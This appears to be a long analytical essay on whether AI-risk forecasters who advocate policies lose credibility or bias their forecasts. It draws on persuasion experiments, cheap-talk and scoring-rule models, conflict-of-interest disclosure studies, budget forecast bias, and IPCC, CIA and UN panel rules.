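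In a further experiment, Alabrese and colleagues separated research on politically charged subjects from open signs of party allegiance. An economist who posted about such research, without showing any party allegiance, lost credibility with people whose politics conflicted with it. Refusing to recommend anything won't fully protect a forecaster from the same reaction. Someone who strongly opposes regulation may distrust a forecaster who puts the risk of an AI disaster at 20%, even if the forecaster never mentions a law.

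### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they tested different kinds of advocacy. Converting some of the results to standard deviations makes them easier to compare:

| Comparison | Audience | Change in the scientist's credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Urging greener gardens, compared with a neutral text | Dutch public | +0.18 |
| Urging a law on hand-washing notices, compared with facts alone | American public | +0.15, not significant |
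| Urging everyone to wear masks, compared with findings alone | American public | +0.06, not significant |
| Urging compulsory flu jabs, compared with facts alone | American public | −0.27 |
| Inviting debate, compared with claiming proof | German opponents of the advice | +0.26 to +0.76 in five cases out of six |

How people respond to a scientist's advocacy clearly depends on what the scientist recommends. They reward or tolerate advice that seems to be for everyone's benefit, such as hand-washing notices, and object to some measures that override their choices, such as compulsory vaccination. No one has established where AI policies would fall. A rule requiring AI companies to report serious incidents is probably closer to the hand-washing notices, and a compulsory halt to AI development is probably closer to compulsory vaccination.

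The manner of the recommendation matters at least as much among people who dislike it. The figures in the last row are mostly larger than the others, although they compare two styles of advocacy and so can't be added to the rest. Trust also depends on what people expect. Beall and colleagues describe an experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, who led some participants to believe that climate scientists aim to persuade and others that they aim to inform. A persuasive message raised trust among people who expected persuasion and lowered it among people who expected information. Advocates therefore have a practical reason, as well as an ethical one, to say at the start that they are advocating.

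The audience's existing views often matter most to an expert's credibility. In the German disputes, someone at one end of the seven-point attitude scale trusted the same scientist between 1.3 and 3 points more than someone at the other end. No change of style had nearly as large an effect.

Comparisons between experiments are still rough because the researchers used different samples, questions and kinds of text. Almost all of them also measured reactions within minutes. *Preregistration* (2026), the plan for a large American study of trust in climate scientists, describes the same problems in research on trust in scientists generally. The study will test 20 messages against the same control texts and question some participants again a week later. It won't settle whether advocacy reduces credibility, because none of the messages compares a scientist who recommends a policy with one who doesn't,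 but its design would suit a study that made that comparison.

### Whether scientists should stay out of politics

In *Science Shouldn't Be Political* (2026), the philosopher Byron Hyde draws the much stronger conclusion from this kind of evidence that scientists should generally avoid political involvement. He accepts that politicised science can still be objective, but thinks it loses too much public trust. According to Bangor University's *New research argues that science shouldn't get involved in politics* (2026), he believes science can't continue without public support, which depends on trust. He allows involvement in rare cases where it benefits science more than the loss of trust harms it, and he wants institutions to put their political activities through an ethics review.

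Hyde relies heavily on *Nature*'s endorsements, which differ from most policy advice because they came from an institution that claims to serve all scientists and backed a candidate rather than a policy. When individual scientists recommended particular policies, the public usually thought no worse of them. The evidence therefore supports Hyde's advice for a scientific journal before an election much better than it supports silence from a forecaster asked about a licensing bill.

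Hyde's exception is also narrow, because it weighs the loss of trust only against benefits to science. A forecaster who believes a law would prevent a disaster would count the lives saved too. He could reply that people who overestimate a danger will always think their own case is the exception, which is a good argument for having somebody else review the decision.

In *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, Pielke uses the same experiments to reach a more limited conclusion. He criticises journals and scientific societies that take sides between parties, but not individual scientists who become advocates. Burgess, in *Toward institutional neutrality in climate change science*, similarly argues that institutions can employ scientists with strong public views as long as they take no official position on most contested questions of value. Epoch AI already works in roughly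 this way. The experiments are consistent with this distinction between institutions and individuals, but they don't test it directly, because none compared the effects of the same endorsement from an institution and from an individual.

AI forecasters can avoid party allegiance more easily than climate scientists can, at least for now. Hawley, a Republican, and Sanders, who votes with the Democrats, both want to restrict AI companies, so support for regulation doesn't clearly signal a party. But if AI comes to affect daily life as much as the pandemic did, the public may want forecasts more while becoming less willing to hear forecasters' opinions. German surveys in *An anchor in troubled times* found that when the pandemic began, more people wanted political decisions about it to rest on science, but more people also thought that scientists should stay out of politics.

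### What is different about officials

None of these experiments used an AI forecaster as the expert or officials as participants, and both gaps limit how well the results apply here. The fictional scientists in the experiments reported research, while AI forecasters often report personal judgments, so trust in the person matters more for forecasters.

Alabrese and colleagues tested one professional audience, 135 journalists from several countries. The journalists rated Republican academics 33% less credible than neutral ones and were 40% less likely to include their opinions in a newsletter. They rated Democratic academics only 5% less credible, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the journalists were liberal, and the conservatives among them were biased in the opposite direction. The journalists evidently judged experts by their politics despite their professional experience,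 and officials may do the same.

Officials have some advantages over the public. They or their staff often deal with the same experts for years and can find out whose information was reliable. The congressional staff who told Bruce Smith that they relied on lobbyists knew what those lobbyists wanted. A Senate subcommittee heard from Kokotajlo even after he published Plan A, though its chairman already favoured tougher rules for AI companies.

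An official may also believe an expert but be unable to use the expert's advice. Pielke recalls asking Frank Press in 2006 why the US National Academy of Sciences, which Press led in the 1980s, had never studied President Reagan's "Star Wars" plan for a defence against nuclear missiles. Press said that about 60% of the Academy's members had signed a petition against the plan, so he believed politicians would have dismissed any report, even one by a balanced committee.

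This is one man's recollection of a study that never happened, so nobody knows how politicians would have reacted. But his account describes a risk that surveys of the public can't detect. Suppose a senator privately trusts a forecaster's estimate and wants to use it to win over a colleague from the other party on a bill. If the forecaster has campaigned for the bill, the colleague has an easy excuse to ignore the estimate. The senator trusts the forecaster as much as before but can make less use of the forecast.

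Researchers could test this by giving legislative staff the same AI forecast in four versions: on its own, with a neutral list of options, with a modest recommendation, and with a claim that the evidence proves the policy. They could then ask how far the staff would revise their own estimates, and whether they would quote the forecast to an opponent. The main difficulty is finding enough people. An experiment that compares two groups usually needs about 16 ÷ *d*² people in each, where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. To detect an effect of 0.2, a little larger than the one in the Dutch experiment, it would need:

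2 × (16 ÷ 0.2²) = 800 people

That is more than the entire membership of Congress. Mauro's survey included 111 security practitioners, and researchers who split a group of that size in two could reliably detect only effects larger than about half a standard deviation. They would need fewer people if they asked each one to rate several advisers, as Alabrese and colleagues did with the journalists.

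## Whether wanting a policy distorts the forecast

A forecaster's support for a law may push the forecast up or down and mislead a senator who relies on it. Economists have modelled how this could happen, and laboratory experiments and government budgets provide evidence that it does. Evidence about AI forecasters is harder to interpret.

### How a small reward shifts a forecast

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a disaster is *p* and reports *r*. An organiser later deducts the squared error from the forecaster's score, which is (1 − *r*)² if the disaster happens and *r*² if it doesn't. This is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster who cares only about the score reports *p*.

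Now suppose that the forecaster also wants a law, and that a higher reported risk makes the law more likely. Each unit of reported risk is worth λ points to the forecaster, whose expected total is:

λ*r* − *p*(1 − *r*)² − (1 − *p*)*r*²

Raising *r* slightly adds λ to the total and costs 2(*r* − *p*) in accuracy. The forecaster does best where these are equal, at *r* = *p* + λ/2. If λ is 0.1, the report is five percentage points too high:

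| Belief | Report | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 6 times |
| 10% | 15% | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 55% | 1.1 times |

The same incentive therefore distorts forecasts of small risks the most, relative to their size. An expert whose employer would dislike an alarming number has the opposite incentive, a negative λ, and might report 5% while believing 10%. The Institute for Progress suggests that outside forecasters may sometimes do better than experts because experts can't always say what they really think without breaching a professional obligation or risking their reputation.

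An official who knew λ could subtract the five points. But λ varies between forecasters, and forecasters may not know their own.

The penalty also restrains a forecaster only if somebody eventually calculates it. If the chance of that is one in ten, the expected penalty is a tenth as large and the best report becomes *p* + λ/0.2. The forecaster who believes 10% now reports 60%. Few real people would go that far, because most dislike lying. But the model implies that exaggeration is most likely when forecasters don't expect anyone to check their forecasts.

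### Why a known bias still costs information

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled advice that nobody scores. In a simple version of their model, a risk is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. An official wants the strictness of a law to equal the risk. An adviser knows the risk and wants the law to be stricter than the official does by an amount *b*, the bias. The official knows *b* but can't check what the adviser says.

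If the risk is 0.2 and the adviser's bias is 0.1, the adviser wants a strictness of 0.3 and would report a risk of 0.3 to an official who believed exact numbers. The official would learn to subtract 0.1, the adviser would then report 0.4, and so on, so exact numbers would become useless.

Vague statements can still be credible. Suppose the adviser says only "low" for a risk below 0.3 or "high" for one above it, and the official responds with the midpoint of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who knows that the risk is 0.2 and wants a response of 0.3 would miss by 0.15 after saying "low" and by 0.35 after saying "high", so the adviser does better by answering honestly. The boundary falls at 0.3 because an adviser who knows that the risk is exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints. In general, the boundary falls at 1/2 − 2*b*, where *b* is the bias. With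 a bias of 0.25 or more, the boundary would be at or below zero, so the adviser can't tell the official anything useful.

Heller (2026), in *Cheap talk and strategic communication*, calculates how much information the official loses. The last column compares the official's error with the error of an official who has no adviser:

| Bias | Distinct messages | Average squared error | Share of the error without advice |
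|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0608 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 100% |

The adviser in this model doesn't deceive the official, who interprets each message correctly and gets the strictness right on average. But the official has to treat a risk of 0.35 and a risk of 0.95 the same way. This also hurts the adviser, whose average squared error with a bias of 0.1 is 0.0408, compared with 0.01 if the official knew the exact risk. An advocate therefore has a selfish reason to want a way to prove that it is reporting a number honestly.

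The messages also differ in precision. With a bias of 0.05, the three ranges are 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1. Someone who wants strict laws is most informative when they report that a risk is low, because they have no motive to make that up.

The model assumes that the adviser is selfish and that nobody can verify the adviser's claims. It fits a forecaster's personal estimate of the chance of extinction much better than it fits METR's measurements of task length, which other researchers can examine.

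### When disclosure makes advice worse

An official who learns that an adviser's institute campaigns for licensing still has to guess how far this has moved the estimate, whereas the official in Crawford and Sobel's model knows the exact size of the bias. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argue that such disclosure can do harm, because people discount the advice too little while advisers exaggerate more. Advisers do so partly to offset the discount they expect and partly because they feel less guilty after giving a warning.

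In one of their experiments, 147 students played the part of either an adviser or an estimator. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from a metre away, read the suggestion and made a guess. Estimators always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers did too, while others earned more if the estimator guessed too high. The full results are in Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*:

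| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure roughly doubled the gap between what advisers believed and what they suggested, from $3.32 to $7.10. Estimators discounted the suggestions a little more, but not enough to make up for this, and their individual guesses became less accurate. Their average guess was still almost exactly the jars' average value of $18.16, but only by luck, because students tended to underestimate the jars and the inflated advice canceled that out.

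Cain and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment, in which 261 people took part and the task was to estimate the sale prices of four local houses, which participants could judge better. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000. This time estimators discounted significantly and in the right direction, but disclosure affected earnings much as before.

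Discounting is difficult because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In another of the dissertation's experiments, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The students' answers shifted strongly toward the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference.

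In some experiments by other researchers, disclosing a conflict of interest reduced bias because advisers had a reputation to protect, faced penalties or worked under a professional norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker (2020) review these experiments in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and argue that they made dishonesty unrealistically easy to detect. In one, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so any suggestion outside it was plainly a lie. Most advisers with a conflict of interest face an uncertain question and sincerely reach the answer that suits them, rather than lying.

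AI forecasters fit that description well. Nobody can show that an estimate of 10% should have been 5%, so a forecaster who leans towards the higher figure has no clear error to admit. Disclosing an adviser's interest is still useful, because the official can then look for another adviser, which the estimators in these experiments could not do. But disclosure doesn't tell the official how much to adjust the estimate.

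### What happens in government budgets

Government budgets offer a better test outside the laboratory, because forecasters find out every year whether they were right. An optimistic forecast lets a finance minister cut taxes or spend more without admitting that it will lead to a deficit. NBER's *Over-Optimism in Official Budget Agencies' Forecasts* (2011) summarises a study of 33 countries by the economist Jeffrey Frankel, who found that official forecasts were too optimistic on average:

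| Years ahead | Growth forecast too high by | Budget balance forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 percentage points | 0.2% of GDP |
| 2 | 1.1 percentage points | 0.8% of GDP |
| 3 | 1.8 percentage points | 1.5% of GDP |

British and American forecasters were too optimistic about the budget balance three years ahead by around 3% of GDP, about the size of the average deficit. They repeatedly predicted that the deficit would disappear, and it never did. The bias grew with the length of the forecast, as greater uncertainty left more room for wishful thinking. Most estimates of catastrophe from AI look much further ahead than three years.

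Some of this optimism was probably honest error, since it was worse during booms, when forecasters tend to assume that growth will last. The effect of budget rules is stronger evidence of a motive. Countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, until the crisis of 2010 most of them predicted every year that they would soon be under the limit, even when they were over it. Countries with such rules made more biased forecasts than countries without them. In the first model's terms, the rule raised λ. A law that paused AI development whenever a forecast passed some level would give forecasters a similar reason to bias their forecasts.

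Chile seems to have avoided the problem. As Frankel (2011) explains in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and its Implications*, since 2000, independent panels of experts have estimated the long-run trends that determine how much of a deficit the government can blame on a temporary downturn. Since then, Chile's official forecasts have not been too optimistic, even in booms.

One country could be an exception, but many others have since created independent fiscal bodies to make or check forecasts. In European Union countries with such a body, official forecasts of the budget balance before interest payments were less optimistic by about 0.7% of GDP on average, though the evidence is much weaker after allowing for other differences between countries and years. *Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) studied 55 European and Latin American countries,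 which created these bodies at different times between 1998 and 2019. Errors in growth forecasts fell within two years of a body's creation, and errors in revenue and spending forecasts fell after four or five. The study measured accuracy, not optimism in particular, but the delay is what one would expect if governments slowly learned that somebody was checking their forecasts.

Independence does not guarantee an unbiased forecast. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, found that the European Commission and the OECD made some of the same errors as the 15 European governments they covered. Staff at the two organisations may have absorbed governments' political bias while trying to learn what the governments knew. Outside forecasters of AI are in a similar position because AI companies hold much of the information they need.

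These studies show that rewarding professional forecasters for a particular answer can bias their forecasts for years. They can't show how large that bias is in forecasts about AI, because most AI forecasters don't work for the people who make the decision.

### Who underestimated AI progress

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the risk of extinction. In a 2023 follow-up, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. At the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20% and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%, both close to their starting estimates. The two groups disagreed much less about what AI would do in the next few years than about what the consequences would be.

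In 2025 the institute scored the tournament's short-term questions. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July. The institute found no clear link between how accurate people were on short-term questions and how much long-term risk they expected.

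Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares more recent forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much: what they expected within six months generally took between six and 18. Some of the misses were large:

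| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours at the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
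| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts on the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

These results offer little support for the idea that campaigners exaggerate what AI will be able to do. The AI Futures Project, which now campaigns openly, has one of the better records. By the project's own estimate, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in its scenario, *AI 2027*. But the scenario underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year on an annualised basis in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion.

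The comparison is an imperfect test, however, because Todd's groups differ in expertise, not in whether they campaign. He also chose which forecasts to discuss, and he has a reason to point out that sceptics were wrong, since he had argued in 2025 that AI might match people at most tasks by 2030.

A biased forecaster can also look skilful when everyone else errs in the opposite direction, just as inflated advice brought the average guess about the coin jars to within two cents of the truth. A forecaster who believed that an AI milestone had a 10% chance but reported 15% would have scored better than an honest colleague who reported 10% every time the milestone was reached. A few years of slow progress would be a better test of whether campaigners lower their forecasts, as well as raise them, in response to evidence.

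Todd blames his forecasting errors on his methods. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often predicted a rate between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain can be a sign of a large one later. Mistakes like these can cause large errors even when a forecaster has no policy in mind.

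### Politics and catastrophe

A good record of forecasting AI's abilities is weaker evidence of a forecaster's judgment about politics. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would lead to models that write notes to themselves and then to AI agents, and he came close on the size of the largest training run in 2024. But he also expected a great wave of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological networks, and neither happened as he described. *AI 2027* has a similar record. Nardo considers its technical forecasts roughly on track, but it predicted that China would centralise its AI development by mid-2026, whereas Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still compete with one another.

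Nardo attributes the difference to method. Forecasters of AI's abilities did well by extending steady trends that others thought too strange to believe, but they have no such trend to extend when predicting how voters will react to an accident or whether China and the United States will negotiate.

Forecasters who recommend laws depend heavily on political forecasts, the kind they are worst at. Kokotajlo's recommendation depends on both a mostly technical estimate of when companies will automate AI research and a partly political claim that a slowdown in America would also slow China. An official has good reason to give the technical forecast more weight than the political one, even if Kokotajlo is equally sincere about both.

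No forecaster has a track record on catastrophe. A forecast of a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 can't be scored for decades, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score it. A forecaster who cares only about the scores they might live to receive would therefore do best to report 0%, whatever they believe.

The policy reward from the first model makes this worse. If only survivors ever score the forecast, the best report is λ ÷ 2(1 − *p*). With λ at 0.1, this gives:

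Belief of 1%: 0.1 ÷ 1.98 ≈ 5.1%

Belief of 10%: 0.1 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 5.6%

The two beliefs differ by a factor of ten, but the forecaster reports almost the same number for both. An official who heard either number would learn how much the forecaster wants the law but hardly anything about the risk. Honest forecasters don't do this, but an official can't use a scoring system to tell which forecasters are honest.

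### Campaigning because of a forecast

People who expect a catastrophe tend to favour strict laws. Wanting these laws might raise their forecasts, or their high forecasts might lead them to want the laws.

Suppose ten honest forecasters estimate the risk of a disaster at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 50%. They share the values in the earlier example, where a law that halves the risk is worth its cost only if the risk is above 8%. Only the four with the highest estimates therefore campaign for the law. Their average estimate is about 26%, while the other six average about 2%, though nobody has exaggerated.

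An official could still get a distorted picture. If only the campaigners ask for meetings, the official will hear an average of 26%, when the median of all ten is 4%. Disclosure wouldn't correct this, since none of the four has anything to disclose. The official would have to seek out people who hadn't asked to be heard. The same thing happens in reverse if the volunteers all think regulation would be a disaster.

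Kokotajlo was publishing forecasts of rapid AI progress in 2021, five years before he asked the Senate to slow it down. This timing is some evidence that his forecasts led to his advocacy, though he may have had private views about policy all along. It is also reassuring when campaigners publish findings that weaken their case, as the AI Futures Project did when it reported that events were moving more slowly than in its own scenario.

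In many people, policy preferences and forecasts probably influence each other. In the coin experiment, advisers who gained from high guesses also gave slightly higher private estimates, even though they earned a bonus for accurate ones. The difference was small enough to be chance, but Cain suggests that some advisers may have persuaded themselves that the higher figures were right. A forecaster who has spent a year telling journalists that the risk is 20% might be embarrassed to find that it is 5%, however they arrived at the first number.

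### Warnings that prevent what they predict

If a government acts on a warning, the forecaster may look wrong because they were right. Suppose that a forecaster puts the risk of a disaster at 20%, and a sceptic puts it at 1%. The forecaster is correct, but the government responds with a law that cuts the risk to 5%. The expected penalty for a report of *r* is then 0.05 × (1 − *r*)² + 0.95 × *r*²:

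| Report | Expected penalty once the law is in force |
|---|---|
| The forecaster's 20% | 0.070 |
| The sceptic's 1% | 0.049 |
| A conditional forecast of 5% with the law | 0.0475 |

The sceptic can expect a better score than the forecaster, despite being badly wrong about the original danger. The forecaster would have done best to report two probabilities at the start, 20% without the law and 5% with it. An organiser could then score whichever applied, though the 20% would remain untested.

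This gives forecasters a ready excuse for false alarms, because anyone whose predicted disaster didn't happen can say that the warning prevented it. The excuse is more credible if people did what the forecaster recommended and if the earlier steps towards the disaster took place. Someone who had warned about attacks on water utilities could point to the failed attempt in Monterrey as evidence that the danger was real. If no attacker had tried, the excuse would be much weaker.

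Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Investors who read that AI will soon automate research may pay for the computing power that makes it possible. A forecast of rapid progress might therefore prove correct partly because people believed it.

### How to make exaggeration costly

A forecaster can reduce these problems by registering forecasts before the outcome is known, in a form that somebody else can score. A registered forecast might look like this:

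> I put the chance that AI agents cause more than $1 billion of damage in 2027 at 12% if Congress passes no licensing law by March, and at 9% if it does. I support the law, but would stop if I came to think it made no difference to the risk. I will publish the result next to this forecast in January 2028.

Including the forecaster's policy view lets readers check later whether the errors tend to support it. One result would show little, but a forecaster who overestimated the danger in most of fifty forecasts would have a bias worth correcting, whatever its cause. The promise to publish also matters, because forecasters are more likely to remember their successes. The law requires Britain's official budget forecaster, the OBR, to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year, according to its *Forecast evaluation report*. An AI forecaster who advises a government could accept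 the same duty voluntarily.

Short-range indicators allow people to test some of the beliefs behind a forecast of catastrophe, but they rarely settle the argument. Suppose that one forecaster puts the risk at 20% and another at 1%. They agree that a certain kind of incident is three times as likely in a world heading for disaster as in one that isn't. If the incident happens, both should multiply their odds by three:

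20%: odds of 0.25 become 0.75, or about 43%

1%: odds of about 0.01 become about 0.03, or about 3%

Both forecasters have changed their minds by the correct amount, but their forecasts are still far apart. To move the second forecaster up to 20%, the incident would have to be about 25 times as likely in the dangerous world as in the safe one. Evidence that strong is rare before a disaster, which may be partly why the worried and sceptical groups barely changed their forecasts in 2023. Indicators are more useful for identifying forecasters who don't change their minds at all.

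Publishing the model behind a forecast also helps, because readers can then check part of the advice. Crawford and Sobel's adviser can offer only vague statements because the official can't check anything more precise. With a published model, a reader who thinks that computing power will triple every year instead of doubling can change that assumption and see how it affects the forecast date. But a large model has many assumptions, and a forecaster who wants a certain answer can get it by choosing assumptions that are each reasonable. A reader can find this out only by varying several at once.

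Forecasters who bet on their forecasts can expect to lose money by exaggerating. In the first model, if betting makes accuracy matter five times as much to the forecaster, the shift falls from λ/2 to λ/10. A forecaster who believes 10% then reports 11% instead of 15%.

Someone who bets on extinction can't collect after winning, but the sceptic can pay them in advance. Suppose the sceptic gives a worried forecaster $100 today, and the forecaster promises to repay a larger sum in 2030 if people are still around. Ignoring interest, a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% breaks even with a repayment of about $101, and a forecaster who puts it at 10% breaks even at about $111. Both should accept any sum in between. A forecaster who publicly says 10% but refuses to repay more than $102 may not believe the 10%, though they may also dislike being in debt.

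Prediction market prices can mislead too. The Institute for Progress argues that anyone manipulating a market has to put money on the wrong side, which attracts other traders to bet against them. This protects large markets much better than small ones. A campaign group with a few thousand dollars could move the price in a market on an obscure AI policy and then quote that price to a senator.

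## Whether one person or body can hold both roles

Most experts who advise governments have policy preferences, and some campaign for them. Institutions that want neutral advice have therefore made rules to keep experts' evidence separate from their preferences. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have worked under such rules for decades, and the two main international reports on AI now have their own.

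### The IPCC's rule

The IPCC describes its work as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. Its authors may work out what a target such as 1.5 degrees of warming would require and cost, but they may not tell governments to adopt it.

Scientists write the full reports, which run to thousands of pages. Government delegates then go through the short summary for policymakers line by line, with authors in the room. Bommasani (2025) explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the evidence. After governments endorse the summary, they are not meant to reopen it in climate negotiations.

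The veto keeps false statements out of a summary, but delegates can still remove true ones. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped write the 2014 report on cutting emissions, complained that delegates had removed almost three-quarters of the summary's text on international cooperation. They cut any passage that made even one government uncomfortable. Delegates also rejected graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income. A summary can therefore avoid recommending policies and still leave out findings that governments dislike.

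Bommasani mentions another criticism, that authors who must agree tend to focus on expected outcomes and play down extreme ones. This would matter more for AI, because experts disagree most about the extreme risks.

The rule restrains the IPCC's reports more than its leaders. In 2009 its chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, told a news agency that as chairman he could take no position on a proposed limit on atmospheric carbon dioxide, but that as a human being he fully supported it. The distinction was clear, but it only worked if journalists repeated it. A year later a council of the world's science academies reviewed the IPCC and warned that its leaders would damage its credibility if they strayed into advocacy. It recommended a conflict-of-interest policy and guidance on who could speak for the organisation.

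### Analysis and policy in American intelligence

Sherman Kent, a historian who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates in the 1950s and 1960s, set out the American doctrine in his 1949 book *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*. He wanted analysts to be close enough to policymakers to know what policymakers needed, but not so close that the analysts lost their objectivity. Analysts would describe the world and leave policymakers to decide what to do about it.

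Kent also found that neutral words could hide disagreement. In 1951 his office warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. He asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Congress did not require the agencies to adopt written standards until 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. The resulting Intelligence Community Directive 203 forbids analysts to shape an assessment to support a policy. They must explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain any change from earlier judgments. The current version also defines terms for probability numerically, so "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%.

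AI forecasters could adopt most of this list now. The duty to explain changes would be particularly useful. A forecaster who raised a risk estimate from 5% to 15% in the month Congress took up a licensing bill would have to tell readers what new evidence had appeared.

In a 1949 review of Kent's book, the political scientist Willmoore Kendall objected that Kent treated the future like a tape already printed inside a machine, which analysts read out to the planners. But planners can change the future, and they need to know where their own actions would make a difference. Kendall was in effect asking for conditional forecasts, which show how outcomes depend on what planners do. An estimate of when companies will automate AI research doesn't show how planners could change that date.

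Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis for much of the 1980s, pushed his staff to work more closely with policymakers because he thought too much of their work was irrelevant. When the Senate considered his nomination to lead the agency in 1991, former analysts accused him of slanting assessments of the Soviet Union to please the White House. He denied it, and the Senate confirmed him. As the dispute illustrates, analysts who keep their distance from policymakers risk producing work that is useless to them, but working closely with them can make the analysis suspect.

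Jack Davis, a CIA analyst who taught analysis for many years, proposed a compromise. Analysts should not choose a policy, but once officials have chosen a goal, analysts can point out opportunities and dangers in pursuing it. Epoch AI's advice on compute thresholds follows the same approach.

Intelligence analysts also give up the freedom to advocate policies publicly, which AI forecasters usually keep. A CIA analyst can't publish an article demanding a policy and brief the president about it the next day.

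### Two reports that avoid recommendations

The *International AI Safety Report* began with the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them, but it "does not make specific policy recommendations". More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to comment on drafts. The writers had full discretion over the content, so governments can't delete a paragraph as they can at the IPCC.

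The United Nations has a separate panel with a wider subject. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its 40 experts are to write a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report each year on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military. Political discussion takes place separately, at the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Panel members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and keep doing so after their appointment. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer.

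The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Three people from the United Nations University helped draft it. They answered to the panel on content and to the university only on administrative matters, so that UN officials could not use them to influence the text.

Reporters at the United Nations briefing that day kept asking for recommendations. One asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before their release. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel and also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, answered that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to supply evidence. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, admitted that this might sound like a cop-out, but said the lack of recommendations was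 why governments in Washington, Beijing and Manila could all use the report. A centre at Fudan University in China praised the report as scientific and non-politicised, which gives her claim a little support.

A reporter from Agence France-Presse objected that the IPCC had spent decades explaining the science without getting governments to act. Bengio replied that the UN had given the political job to the Dialogue, and that he and Ressa took part in policy debates elsewhere. He thinks truth and preferences are different kinds of thing, and that mixing them distorts the truth. He cited the wrangling over IPCC summaries as an example, and said people who had seen it advised the panel to keep science and policy apart.

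This arrangement avoids the deletions that Stavins complained about. But no government has agreed to anything in the panel's report, so any of them can ignore it.

### What a consensus leaves out

Ressa told reporters that forty scientists who have to agree do not drift towards the most alarming claim. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That is true of one kind of statement. Take the ten forecasters from the earlier example, whose estimates of a disaster run from 0.1% to 50%:

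| Who must agree | "The risk is at least ..." | "The risk is at most ..." |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.1% | 50% |
| Any nine | 0.5% | 30% |

All ten forecasters can sign both statements in the first row. The same panel, with the same evidence, would sound relaxed if it published only the first and worried if it published only the second. Requiring unanimity doesn't settle which one to publish. An official would learn more from the ten separate estimates.

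A report can lean towards a policy even if it avoids the word "recommend". Calling one change the most urgent comes close to recommending it. Ressa told the briefing that, according to the panel, the most urgent change in governance is to regulate the systems that spread manipulation rather than individual pieces of content.

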